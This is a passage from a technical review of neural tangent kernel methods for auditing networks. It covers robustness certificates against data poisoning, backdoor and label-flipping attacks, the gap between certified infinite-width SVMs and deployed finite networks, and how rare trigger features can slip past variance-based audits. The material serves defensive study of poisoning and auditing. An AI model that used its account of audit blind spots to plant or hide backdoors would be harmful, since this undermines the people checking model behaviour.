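None of these models was in the kernel regime, so no theorem explains why the method works. Lin calls it a conjecture motivated by theory. The evidence is also only correlational, because no experiment has changed an eigenvector's direction in the network and measured the effect on the output. For an auditor, a match between an eigenvector and a feature is therefore a hypothesis to test by intervention. Interpreting eigenvectors that match no feature on a prepared list will be a larger challenge.

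### Certificates against poisoned training data

A robustness certificate proves that a prediction stays the same whatever an attacker does within stated limits. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can slightly change the features of some training examples. Certifying a prediction directly would require retraining the network on every dataset the attacker could produce.

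Infinite-width theory avoids this. With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses the NTK to measure similarity. The SVM classifies an input by its weighted similarities to the training examples. Gosch and colleagues calculate how much each kernel entry can change under the permitted changes to the data. They then use an optimization program to find a lower limit on the score that any retrained SVM could give the original answer. If this limit is positive, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

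The method was applied to graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. It certified some predictions even when the attacker could alter every labeled example. It was close to exact for small changes and more pessimistic for larger ones.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, extended the approach to attackers who flip training labels. Their certificate is exact at infinite width, but the calculation is feasible only for a few hundred labeled examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made it fast enough for standard image datasets. They regularize the SVM so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever its label. For two classes, labeled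 1 and −1, the prediction is then the sign of

Σ yᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ).

Suppose five training examples contribute 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6 to a prediction, for a total of 2.0. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the first example's label lowers the total the most, to 0.2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −1.4. So no single flip changes the prediction, but these two together do.

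On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training data. An earlier method, which trains many networks on separate parts of the data and takes a vote among them, certified no predictions against more than 500 flipped labels.

### Whether the certificate covers the deployed network

The certificates hold with certainty for the SVM and for an infinitely wide network. Gosch and colleagues state that all their results concern the infinite-width limit, and they trained SVMs rather than finite networks. A theorem shows that, with high probability, the output of a network of width N differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times (log N)/√N. This ratio is 0.13 at N = 4,096 and 0.014 at N = 1,000,000, but an auditor can't calculate an error bar from it without the constant.

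The certificate carries over to the finite network only if the worst score an attacker can cause in the SVM is larger than the difference between the two models' scores. In the case with five training examples, the SVM's score after one flip is 0.2. If the finite network's score can differ from the SVM's by 0.3, a single flip might change the network's answer despite the certificate. The bound on the difference must also hold for every dataset the attacker could produce, not just the clean one.

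Sabanayagam and colleagues write that the certificate becomes "incomplete" for a network that isn't wide enough. In this field, the word normally means that a certificate understates robustness, which is safe. But if the certificate doesn't account for a difference between the network and the SVM, it can also overstate robustness, which is unsafe.

Small relative errors matter because each label has little influence. If 50,000 training examples have roughly equal influence, an error of 1% of their combined influence has the same effect as flipping 250 labels, a quarter of the number flipped in the largest attack certified on CIFAR-10.

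Recent work by Zhu estimates that 14,000 to 18,000 neurons are enough to bring the starting kernel close to its infinite-width limit for 32 examples in 16 dimensions. An earlier bound required about a hundred times as many. The dataset is still tiny, and the estimate covers only the start of training.

The certified image classifiers are also unusually simple. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a pretrained network to turn the images into features and certified only the classifier trained on those features. For CIFAR-10, this classifier had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function. To certify finite-width networks, they used a different method, which bounds how far poisoned data can move the weights during training. They describe its guarantees as very loose.

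A developer who needs the guarantee can deploy the SVM itself, which avoids the width problem. For an ordinary network that learned its own features, the certificate describes a different classifier.

### When fine detail may be discarded

The certificates give worst-case guarantees, but for a network that is not used in practice. Cumulant propagation and the NTK surrogates work on actual networks, but their accuracy figures are averages, so their worst-case errors may still be large.

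For example, suppose a description of a network keeps its 10 most important internal directions and discards 990 others, each of which can raise or lower the output by 0.003. If their signs are random, the total effect is typically √990 × 0.003, or about 0.09. The total rises to almost 3 if an attacker finds an input on which all the signs agree. An auditor who tested only random inputs would conclude that the description was accurate to within a few tenths.

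Greenspan and colleagues propose tools to establish when such details are safe to ignore. The tools borrow from renormalization, a method physicists use to remove fine detail step by step while preserving large-scale predictions. The user would specify a set of features, an order from coarse to fine, a cutoff, an observable and an error budget. Each tool would return a shorter list of features, ranked by importance for that observable, and a bound on the combined influence of everything below the cutoff.

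The empirical NTK provides one candidate. Its eigenvectors are the features, their eigenvalues give the order, and a sharp drop in the eigenvalues, like those Lin found for modular addition, suggests a cutoff. One can then perturb the network only along the discarded directions and measure whether the observable changes by more than the budget allows. If it does, Greenspan and colleagues suggest four possible reasons:

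- The order from coarse to fine doesn't match how the network organizes its features.
- The cutoff is in the wrong place.
- The measure of importance doesn't suit the computation.
- A feature is "dangerously irrelevant", a term from physics for something that seems to fade at coarser scales but still affects large-scale behaviour.

Features that cause rare failures are especially easy to discard by mistake. A feature that equals 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on all others has a variance of about 0.001, while a feature that is equally often 1 and −1 has a variance of 1. A cutoff based on variance would remove the rare feature first, even if it triggers the behaviour the auditor fears. The auditor therefore has to choose that behaviour as the observable and include inputs that might trigger it.

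Greenspan and colleagues propose a research agenda and don't yet have a general tool. They are unsure which methods from physics will carry over, and expect guarantees proved in idealized cases to weaken in realistic ones. They consider a probabilistic bound on everything below the cutoff more achievable than a strict one. The difference matters to an auditor worried about deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the exceptions that a probabilistic bound permits. The perturbation test has a similar weakness. Finding one harmful perturbation proves that the discarded detail matters, but a search that finds none may have missed one.
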